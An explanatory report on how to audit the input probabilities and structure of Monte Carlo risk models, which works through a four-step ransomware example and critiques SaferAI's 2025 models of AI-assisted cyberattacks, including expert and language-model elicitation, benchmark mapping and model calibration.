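# Auditing the input probabilities of simulation-based risk models

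## What is a simulation-based risk model, and what can be wrong with it?

A simulation-based risk model is a set of linked quantities that a computer uses to estimate how much harm an activity may cause. The model builder breaks a possible harm into steps and amounts, such as how often people attempt a certain crime, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much the victim loses when it does. The builder then gives each quantity a probability distribution, meaning the values it could take and how likely each one is. The computer draws one value for every quantity, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of harm, which a reader can use to find the average, a range, or the chance that harm exceeds some limit. Banks and the nuclear industry have long relied on such models, and researchers now build them for harm from advanced AI.

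Statisticians call the repeated drawing Monte Carlo simulation. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its own risk assessors, defines it as a method from the 1940s that uses statistical sampling to approximate the solution of an equation or model. More draws bring the answer closer to what the equation and the inputs imply, but they don't correct errors in either, so a long and careful simulation can still give a badly wrong estimate. The fault may lie in the input distributions or in the model's structure: which steps and quantities it contains, how they combine, and which of them depend on each other. An outside reviewer, independent of the people who supplied the probabilities, may have to work out whether the inputs or the structure is at fault.

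### An example with four steps

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year on companies' computer networks, or 1,000 attacks in all. To succeed, an attacker must get into the network (probability 0.5), gain administrator rights (0.4), stay undetected long enough (0.5), and lock the company's files (0.5). Each successful attack costs the victim $2 million.

- Chance that an attack succeeds: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05
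- Successes per year: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Loss per year: 50 × $2 million = $100 million

The numbers are fictitious, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each required step, and the damage from a successful attack.

Multiplying the four chances assumes that the steps are independent. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. The chance that both happen is always the chance of the first times the conditional probability of the second, which is the chance of the second given that the first has happened. A model builder can ignore the condition and multiply the plain chances only if the events are independent. The example therefore assumes that a group with administrator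 rights is no more likely to stay undetected than any other group.

When steps depend on each other, a model builder can use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with a node for each quantity, arrows from each quantity to the ones it influences, and a table of conditional probabilities for each node. In the example, a node for a group's skill could have arrows to the second and third steps. Bayesian networks are often combined with Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the risk from attackers without AI as a Bayesian network, then uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the overall distribution of risk. FAIR, a leading method for expressing cyber risk in money, already uses Monte Carlo simulation, and according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have proposed adding Bayesian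 networks to similar frameworks.

### What a simulation adds to a single number

Even if every chance in the example were known exactly, the loss would not be $100 million every year. There might be 43 successes in one year and 58 in another, just as throws of a fair die differ. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) uses the die to illustrate aleatory uncertainty, which is variation that more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when nobody has established the value of a fixed number, and more data can reduce it. This report uses EPA's plainer terms for the two, variability and uncertainty.

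Now suppose the model builder replaces the fixed 0.4 chance of gaining administrator rights with a distribution, because they believe only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely. The rest of the model stays the same.

| | Second step fixed at 0.4 | Second step anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
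| Range that holds about 90% of simulated years | $78 million to $124 million | $30 million to $174 million |
| Chance of a loss above $150 million | about 1 in 4,000 | about 16 in 100 |

The average stays the same, because 0.4 is still the middle of the distribution and the loss rises in proportion to this chance. But the range becomes much wider, and a loss above $150 million, which was extremely unlikely before, becomes a serious possibility. A decision maker who saw only the $100 million figure would have missed this.

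The 16% is an average over possible values of the chance at the second step, so it does not mean that such a loss would occur about one year in six. That chance has one particular value, even if nobody knows it. Losses above $150 million come about once in 4,000 years if the value is 0.4, and in about nine years out of ten if it is 0.7.

A two-level simulation separates uncertainty about the inputs from chance variation in the outcomes. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the procedure for risk analyses that rest on expert opinion. The simulation draws a value for the uncertain parameters, runs a whole sample of outcomes with that value fixed, then draws another value and repeats. In the example, the outer draw might set the probability of the second step at 0.62. Losses over a thousand simulated years at 0.62 would average about $155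 million, and the next outer draw would give a different average. In *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2017) average the inner runs and then examine the extreme end of those averages to see how bad the expected outcome could be, given what is unknown about the inputs. In the example, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average loss is above roughly $168 million.

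Engineers meet the same problem when they calculate whether a structure will hold. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take a structure whose strength has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those figures are known, the probability of failure is about 0.0027. If they are uncertain, the probability of failure has a distribution instead of a single value. Li and colleagues find that analysts still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and warn that this can bias the analysis. Separating them also helps a reviewer see what better evidence could change. Better evidence about the second step could narrow the right-hand column of the table towards the left-hand one, but no evidence would remove the year-to-year spread in the left-hand column.

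### Four places where an error can enter

Risk analysts commonly distinguish model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that this distinction is too crude because it leaves out calculation errors and failures of the background theory. In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2013) describes separate checks for the conceptual model, the data, the computer program, and the accuracy of the output for its intended purpose. A similar division suits an audit of a risk estimate, because errors can enter through the model's structure, the input distributions, the computation or the use of the result.

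A structural error would remain even if every input distribution were right. Suppose half of the 50 groups are skilled. Skilled groups have a 0.7 chance of gaining administrator rights and a 0.8 chance of staying undetected, while the others have chances of 0.1 and 0.2. The averages across all groups are still 0.4 and 0.5, so a reviewer who checked those two inputs would find nothing wrong. But groups that pass one step tend to pass the other too, so the chance of passing both is 0.29 instead of the 0.20 that independence implies, and the expected loss is $145 million instead of $100 million. A missing pathway is also a structural error. For instance, some attackers might be able to buy administrator rights from an insider and skip the first two steps. No input distribution can represent such a pathway if nobody has thought of it. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation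 in Risk Management*, use the word ignorance for cases in which analysts do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms at all.

An input error is a difference between an input distribution and the one that the evidence supports or that holds in the world. For example, the 0.4 might come from security tests on small firms, while the criminal groups attack large firms, where the chance is 0.2. The true expected loss would then be $50 million. EPA notes that whether the available data represent the population under study is often a serious issue. It also warns that readers may mistake distributions based on expert judgement for ones based on hard data, unless the analyst documents where judgement was used. This warning matters for AI risk models because their builders rely heavily on experts.

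The distinction between these two kinds of error depends partly on how the builder structures the model. If the example had included a node for skill but the node's table had contained the wrong conditional probabilities, the same $45 million shortfall would count as an input error.

Computation errors can make a model's results wrong even when its structure and inputs are correct on paper. If a programmer forgets the fourth step, 10% of simulated attacks succeed and the estimated loss doubles to $200 million. Such mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found error rates on the order of 88% in spreadsheets in everyday use, and studies of hospital drug charts that imply a wrong dose in 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk assessment.

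A simulation can also stop too soon. With the second step fixed at 0.4, a run of 1,000 simulated years estimates the average loss to within about $1 million, but has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no year with a loss above $150 million. EPA tells assessors to check that the extremes of the output have settled as well as the average, and to use more runs than they think necessary. Statistical methods can measure the error from too few runs, but only that error, so a narrow margin around a simulated average is not evidence that the inputs are good. Jeon, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Simulation Output*, distinguish the effect of too few runs from the effect of too little real-world data behind the inputs, and their methods for measuring the effect of too few runs assume that the model is free of error.

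Finally, someone can misuse a correct result. The $100 million in the example covers all the harm that the 50 groups do. If they would have done $80 million of it without AI, the uplift, or increase due to AI, is only $20 million. An official who compares the full $100 million with a limit on harm caused by AI makes a mistake that no check of the model would uncover. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it.

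### Three questions for a reviewer

"Is this model right?" can mean at least three things: whether the calculation is correct, whether the cited evidence justifies the inputs, and whether the inputs are true. Each question requires different material and skills, and a reviewer may be able to answer one but not another.

A reviewer has to be able to repeat the calculation to check it. EPA asks for all the formulas, the details of every input distribution, the names of the models and software, and a record of the random number seeds (the starting values that let a second computer reproduce the same draws). A competent programmer, even one who knows nothing about crime, can then confirm that the inputs of the example lead to $100 million.

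It is harder to check whether the evidence justifies the inputs. Suppose the model builder supports the 0.4 with records of 200 attacks in which the intruder got into the network and, in 80 cases, went on to gain administrator rights. The reviewer needs to see the records and ask who the attackers were, how old the cases are, and whether failed attempts were as likely to be recorded as successful ones. If these checks find no problems, the sample supports a probability between about 0.33 and 0.47 for attackers of that type. It would not by itself justify the same range for next year's attackers, who may have better tools.

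Accountants already make these distinctions when they examine company forecasts, which also rest on assumptions about the future. *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, requires the accountant to test whether the computations are mathematically accurate and whether the preponderance of information supports each significant assumption. The accountant gives no assurance that the forecast will come true. One of the standard's sample reports covers a forecast in which 23% of net income comes from a stake in another company. That company has made no forecast of its own, so the accountant cannot find support for the figure and declines to give any opinion on the forecast. The standard does not allow the accountant to approve the forecast except for that one assumption, because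 such a report would be hard to interpret. An outside reviewer of an AI risk model who cannot see the basis for an important probability is in much the same position.

A well-justified input can still be false, for example if attackers change their methods after the last records were made. It is also possible for a poorly justified input to be true by luck. Sargent concedes that there is little anyone can do to determine whether data are correct, beyond collecting them carefully, testing them against known relationships and investigating outliers.

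Ord and colleagues show how much this can matter when the stated risk is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk assessment supplies only the probability of X given A, while the probability that a decision maker needs is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an assessment puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The correction matters less when the stated probability is higher. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

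## Where do the probabilities in AI risk models come from?

The builder of an AI risk model can base an input distribution on measured frequencies, data from a similar process, the judgement of human experts, or the answers of a language model told to act as an expert. Many models mix these sources, sometimes within a single number. How far an outside reviewer can retrace an estimate depends on how well the builder documented it.

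| Source | Trail the builder can leave | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Measured frequency | The dataset or statistic, with its dates and definitions | Cases that nobody recorded, such as failed attacks |
| Similar process | Data on the other process, and the argument for the likeness | Whether the likeness holds for AI |
| Human experts | The exact question, each expert's figures and written reasons | The experience behind the judgement |
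| Language model | The prompts, the model version, the settings and every answer | Why the model produced that figure and not another |

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, used all four in the nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that it published in December 2025. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the full derivation of one model's baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. In this model, criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware to lock the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand payment. SaferAI's best guesses are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplied together, these give $102 million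 of damage a year.

### How the baseline mixes data and assumption

No source counts the groups directly, so SaferAI estimated their number. It started from LockBit, a criminal service that rented out ransomware and had 193 customers, or affiliates, at its peak. It assumed that the three largest services had 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones had 50 each, for a total of 700. It then assumed that about 200 of these affiliates were ten-person groups, that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those that did both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the groups still left broke in through a software flaw. This gives about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to ten.

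Some of these percentages come from published surveys, but the surveys disagree. Three sources put the share of ransomware cases that involve data theft between 83% and 96%, while another found a second method of extortion in only 41%. SaferAI chose the 41% figure as the most directly usable. If it had used 90% instead, the model would contain about 21 groups, and the baseline loss would double.

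SaferAI found almost no data on failed attacks, so it estimated the number of attempts in three ways: 150 from the hours a group could work, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. It settled on 200. To get 350, SaferAI assumed that each of the ten members has three or four successes a year and that 10% of attempts succeed. But later in the same model it uses a 6.4% chance of success, which would raise the 350 to about 550. Much of the evidence also counts successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model "affiliate" means the whole group. If it means that here too, the estimate would be about 35 instead of 350. Reviewers can find these problems only because SaferAI published its working.

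The ransom figure is an example of borrowing from a similar process. A survey gave an average payment of $106,000 for companies of this size. SaferAI treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey, to get a mean payment of $550,000. This uses demands as a proxy for payments and one year's data as a proxy for another's. A builder can also borrow a whole distribution, for instance by assuming that delays caused by a faulty AI system in a warehouse will vary as much as delays caused by older software did. Even excellent records of the older software cannot establish that AI fails in the same way.

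One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and SaferAI usually accepted the expert's proposed changes. To test such reviews, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer a model with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. They raised the chance that the attacker's code runs from 50% to 85%, raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting useful data from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, but the evidence is thin. They had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. The published log also omits the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine values, so readers cannot tell how often the reviewer objected to those.

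The test also shows how loosely the data constrain the estimates. The genuine case for 50% and the false case for 85% both rely on a security firm's finding that 6% of its alerts concerned suspicious scripts. That share of alerts does not measure how many attacks the firm missed. In the published log, the genuine reasons for all three values end with a warning that the sources are weak. The published baseline includes the same three values without that warning.

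### Benchmark scores as inputs

To estimate uplift, SaferAI had to link what an AI system can do to what a criminal could do with it. It used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap to run and allow comparison between systems. It chose two of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had rewarded people for finding. Its tasks have no reliable ranking, so SaferAI had a language model rank them by four methods, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

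Each input then depends on one of the two benchmarks. The link is fairly direct for breaking into a network, because BountyBench includes flaws in internet-facing software. It is remote for ransom negotiation, where SaferAI used Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, and strong encryption may put pressure on a victim. SaferAI concedes that neither benchmark is ideal and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either. No controlled data connect a benchmark score to any of these inputs, so the link is a matter of judgement.

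SaferAI asked experts to supply that judgement. According to Murray and colleagues, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed at a certain step, given the hardest task that the system can solve. A system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and the experts were to assume that it could also solve every easier task. They also had to infer the system's broader abilities, which the task does not measure, so two experts could agree about the task and still have quite different AI systems in mind.

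SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This was a convenience sample, and the published record does not show whether the other 34 would have answered differently. The nine worked only on the ransomware model for smaller companies. It had ten uncertain factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them in an online workshop, and then make them all again. To limit the work, SaferAI did not ask about steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

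SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the uplift in the other eight risk models. It gave Claude five fictional identities, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and took one set of estimates from each. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values. These estimates are in some ways easier to audit than those of human experts, because a reviewer with the prompts and the same version of Claude can repeat the procedure. Getting the same answer again would show that the procedure is stable, but not that the estimates are accurate.

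### From four numbers to a distribution

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies within the range. A simulation needs a full distribution, so SaferAI fits a curve to these four numbers. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 1. For quantities such as the number of groups it uses the PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. If *m* is the best guess, which SaferAI treats as the most likely value, the mean of the PERT curve is

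(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

The choice of curve can change the estimate that the expert or builder intended. For example, SaferAI gives the baseline number of groups a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 40 that should hold 90% of the probability. A PERT curve that peaks at 10, stays above zero and has 5% of its probability above 40 must also have 5% below about 3, so it cannot match the lower figure of 1. Its long upper tail raises the mean to about 18. Multiplying the best guesses gives a loss of $102 million, but a simulation that draws the number of groups from this curve gives a much higher average loss. A reviewer needs to see both the four numbers and the fitted curve, because both are inputs.

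For each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, so each run reflects one person's view. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks at $1 million each and another expects 100 attacks at $10 million each. Sampling one expert at a time gives a loss of either $10 million or $1 billion, with an average of $505 million. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would drop to about $303 million, and half the runs would combine estimates in a way that neither expert believes. The method still misses some links between factors. For example, Murray and colleagues note that more criminals may try an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but their method does not measure how the two vary together.

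The simulation also models only one level of uncertainty. The experts estimate averages, such as the mean chance of success over many attempts, and the spread in the result comes only from uncertainty about those averages. SaferAI's distribution therefore does not give the probability of a single very bad year, and Murray and colleagues advise modelling extreme events separately.

### Does each step depend only on the one before?

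When steps depend on each other, the model builder needs the chance of each step given success at all the earlier ones. SaferAI simplified this by asking its experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous step alone. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, this gives the same overall probability, because failure at any step makes the whole attack fail.

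That argument has a gap. Suppose an attack has three steps, which attackers can try separately, and half the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers have a 0.8 chance of passing the first step and the same chance of passing the third, while the others have a 0.2 chance at each. Everyone has a 0.5 chance at the second. The true chance of passing all three is 0.17. But because skill doesn't affect the second step, the chance of passing the third given only that the attacker passed the second is 0.5, and SaferAI's formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This is about a quarter too low, even though all three steps are necessary for the attack.

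Now suppose that only those who pass the first step can try the second. Everyone who passes the second step has therefore passed the first, so 80% of them are skilled, and their chance of passing the third step is 0.68. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.17, which is correct. In general, the shortcut is safe if success at a step requires success at all earlier steps. It can also hold if the earlier steps give no further information about the next step once the result of the previous one is known, but the builder would have to defend that separate assumption.

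SaferAI's steps probably do not meet the first condition. They come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do inside a network, and SaferAI acknowledges that attackers do not always follow its order and may use the same tactic several times. For example, the step of running malicious code covers every machine the attacker reaches, so part of it happens after steps listed later. SaferAI argues that tying all the inputs to benchmark scores helps capture the links between steps. This can account for links due to the AI system, but even when the score is fixed and every attacker has the same system, skilled attackers will still tend to do better at several steps.

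The estimates may account for more of the earlier steps than the formula does. In explaining its baseline probability of collecting data, SaferAI assumes that the attacker gained administrator rights several steps earlier. If the experts made similar assumptions, they supplied the full conditional probabilities without being asked to. To check, a reviewer would need the exact wording the experts saw and their written reasons.

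### What SaferAI's checks exposed

SaferAI compared the human estimates with one another and with the baseline. One expert had put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. SaferAI also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they recognised that their view was unusual. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly did this. These comparisons don't measure calibration, because the whole group could agree and be wrong.

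The ransomware model for smaller companies allowed a comparison of the nine experts' estimates with the language model's. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Multiplying the inputs can produce such a gap. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, even if every probability agrees. SaferAI suggests that the language model resembles the more cautious experts, but the comparison cannot show whose estimates are more accurate.

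The language model's answers were also less orderly. Some of the estimates fell as the tasks became harder, although an AI system that can solve harder tasks should be at least as useful to a criminal. In the same ransomware model, the most likely value for the chance that a victim pays was 34% with the AI systems of 2025 and 30% with a system that could solve everything in both benchmarks. The simulated yearly losses also varied very widely, and with the AI systems of 2025, 90% of them fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion.

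AI appeared to reduce the expected harm in two of the nine models, those for espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two reasons. The first is the language model's rationale that the AI tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them, which could be true. The second is a statistical artefact. The language model often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower and more symmetrical one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the example with 10 groups, the lopsided curve has a mean of 18, while a narrow, symmetrical curve around 10 has a mean of 10. The expected number of attackers therefore drops by almost half, although the most likely number is still 10.

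The prompts may also have contributed to the first reason. In the prompts they published, Murray and colleagues tell the language model to account for "real-world friction", warn that errors by the AI system make failure more likely, and mention possible decreases when they ask for the lowest plausible value. A mention of friction in the model's output is therefore not independent evidence of it. A reviewer could separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own judgement by removing these instructions and running the estimates again.

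SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. It published them so that critics could say which numbers they dispute, and critics can do so for at least the one model whose derivations are published in full.

### What happens when the scores change

The results that SaferAI labels as current describe AI systems of October 2025 at the latest. Scores had been rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those that its developer, Anthropic, ran in 2025. The BountyBench score was older than the rest of the study, because nobody had added newer systems to the benchmark's public ranking. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the "current" results are no longer estimates of present risk.

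Even in 2025, turning a benchmark score into a model input took a lot of interpretation. The best AI agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, with three tries at each. SaferAI ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 (SaferAI's list is longer than the 40 flaws usually cited). SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed at or below 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the model treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

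The human experts had not made estimates for task 14, so SaferAI used the hardest task ranked below it that the experts had considered, a flaw in a program called LibreChat. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* ranks this task 13th in its explanation, but the list of selected tasks ranks it 16th. If it is 16th, SaferAI should have followed its rule and used the task ranked 3rd, which is much easier, and the experts' estimates for "current" AI would probably have been lower.

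Some of the estimates remain usable as AI systems' scores improve, because the experts estimated what would follow if a system could solve a given task. A user can move the risk model to a harder task without asking them again. But once a system can solve the hardest task that SaferAI selected, further progress cannot change any input, even if the next system is much more useful to criminals. For the same reason, SaferAI's own criteria rule out benchmarks on which the best systems get near-perfect scores.

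The estimates can also become outdated in ways that benchmark scores don't show. Some experts at the workshop said that earlier AI systems that were good at programming tended to be good at negotiation too, but that newer training methods had weakened this link. If so, a Cybench score is a weaker guide to a newer system's skill at ransom negotiation, and the experts' answers describe a kind of AI that developers no longer build. The risk models also hold defences constant, although companies may respond to AI-assisted attacks with better protection. A reviewer should therefore check when the experts made their judgements, as well as the date of the score.

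### Other domains and other kinds of data

Models of biological misuse have the same problem, with less data. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti (2025) on bioterrorism, and by Halstead and Righetti (2025) on computer worms, that turns hypothetical test results into estimates of risk. One question in this work is how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. A well-run trial could measure such a change in students' ability, but not how many people would want to use that ability or how often an attempt would start an epidemic.

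The history of biological attacks is of little help in estimating those inputs. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the rate, but the true rate could be anywhere below that bound. They also expect fewer people to have expertise in both biology and AI than in both cybersecurity and AI, so an elicitation on biological risk would have fewer experts to consult.

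Larger datasets can also be harder for a reviewer to check. Murray and colleagues cite a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks, far more than SaferAI had. The records came from Google's threat intelligence teams, and SaferAI describes the dataset as privileged. SaferAI's own baseline rests on weaker evidence, but most of it is public, so an outsider can recalculate the ten groups from the cited sources. A private dataset may provide more accurate inputs, but an outsider cannot check the count.

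## Can errors in structure be told apart from errors in the inputs?

Suppose the four-step model of network attacks predicts 50 successes in a year, and investigators count about 100. If each attack had a 5% chance of success, the count would differ from 50 by more than 14 in only about one year in twenty, so a gap of about 50 almost certainly means the model contains an error.

The error could be in an input. If the chance of gaining administrator rights is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the model predicts 100 successes.

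The error could also be structural. Suppose all four averages are right, but half the attackers are skilled and have chances 40% above average at every step, while the other half have chances 40% below average. A skilled attacker succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.56 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.192, and an unskilled one with probability 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.006. This gives about 99 successes per 1,000 attacks, 96 of them by skilled attackers. The original model predicts only about half as many because it treats the steps as independent.

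A reviewer can't use the small gap between 99 and 100 to choose between the two explanations, because a chance of 0.794 at step two would also give 99. With that chance, if each attack is equally likely to come from a skilled or an unskilled attacker, the yearly totals would vary in exactly the same way under both explanations, so a reviewer couldn't tell them apart even with a hundred years of totals.

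### What data on the steps in between can show

The two explanations imply different outcomes at the steps leading to a successful attack. The table shows the share of attackers who pass each step, among those who passed all the earlier ones.

| | Original model | Step two raised to 0.8 | Mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
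| Stay undetected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Lock the files | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Successes per 1,000 attacks | 50 | 100 | 99 |

If skill is mixed, 70% of the attackers who get into the network are skilled, so the share of them who gain administrator rights is 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.46. Each later step removes more of the unskilled attackers, so the pass rate rises again.

Thirty well-documented break-ins would usually be enough to choose between the explanations. About 24 of the intruders would gain administrator rights if the chance is 0.8, and about 14 if skill is mixed. A reviewer who used 20 as the cutoff would choose wrongly at most about 3% of the time. But the thirty cases must include attacks that failed later on, because in attacks that ended with locked files, every intruder passed every step. This is a serious obstacle, since SaferAI found almost no data on failed attacks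 for its ransomware model.

### Why the total is not enough

Statisticians met the same problem when they fitted computer models of physical systems to measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for errors in the model itself, and tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. (By calibration they mean fitting a model's parameters to data.) Their method rests on the equation

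observation = model output at the fitted parameters + discrepancy + noise.

In symbols, *z* = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*. Here *x* stands for the conditions of the observation, such as the size of the company under attack, and *θ* for the unknown parameters. The discrepancy *δ* is the systematic gap between the model and reality, and the noise *ε* is random error in the observation. The original version also multiplies the model's output by an unknown constant (Li and Xiong, 2026, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*).

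In the attack example, the observation is 100. If the chance at step two is 0.4, the model's output is 50 and the discrepancy is 50. If the chance is 0.6, they are 75 and 25, and if it is 0.8, they are 100 and zero. All three chances fit the observation perfectly. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) makes the general point that for any value of the parameters, some discrepancy makes the model match reality exactly. Even unlimited observations would reveal only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy.

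Leaving the discrepancy out does not solve the problem. O'Hagan demonstrates this with a simple machine that turns effort into work. In the model, work equals effort times a fixed efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The real machine loses more to friction as effort rises, so its output at effort *x* is 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*). With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the fitted efficiency is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations it is 0.571 and the standard deviation falls to 0.012, so the analyst becomes much more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

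The example also shows that correcting an input can make a forecast worse if the model's structure is left wrong, which is a risk when auditing inputs one at a time. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. With unlimited data from the same range, the fitted efficiency would be 0.565, and the model would predict 3.4. With the true efficiency of 0.65, it would predict 3.9. The fitted value gives the better forecast because its error partly compensates for the missing friction.

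Another of O'Hagan's examples is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. When the analyst fits a slightly wrong model to 91 observations from the early part of the temperature curve, the estimated peak is 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

When O'Hagan adds a discrepancy term to the model of the machine, the range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider, as it should, but still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more observations, but those far outside it remain unreliable because the data don't show how the discrepancy behaves there. This is a problem for AI risk models, which usually estimate what will happen with AI systems more capable than those already in use.

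Knowledge of the discrepancy from another source does help. An engineer knows, for example, that friction causes no loss at zero effort and that losses grow as effort increases. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recover the true efficiency only when they build realistic knowledge of this kind into the analysis, and they give theoretical arguments that this result is typical. More data cannot always replace such knowledge. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the analyst's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can keep affecting the parameter estimates however much data arrives.

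Li and Xiong state one such assumption precisely. They divide the discrepancy into an intrinsic part, which remains when the parameters have their true values, and a parametric part, which comes from using wrong values. To separate the two, the analyst must choose as many sets of conditions as there are parameters and specify the average intrinsic discrepancy in each set, with zero as the default. The parameters must also affect the average discrepancy under these conditions in distinguishable ways. In a test on mirrors for chip manufacturing, the method predicted the mirrors' behaviour well at temperatures far above those in the data.

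A reviewer of the attack model might assume that its structure is right for attacks by a single group whose skill doesn't vary. The reviewer could then fit the chance at step two to that group's results and attribute any remaining error across all groups to the structure. This conclusion would depend on the assumption about the single group.

Like data on intermediate steps, data on several outputs can help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists this as a remedy, because a wrong parameter and a wrong structure rarely distort every output in the same pattern. But there is no general rule for how much a given set of outputs will reveal. In a lithium-ion battery study in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), the data constrain some parameters strongly and others only weakly, so predicting the outputs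 better does not prove that the parameters are right.

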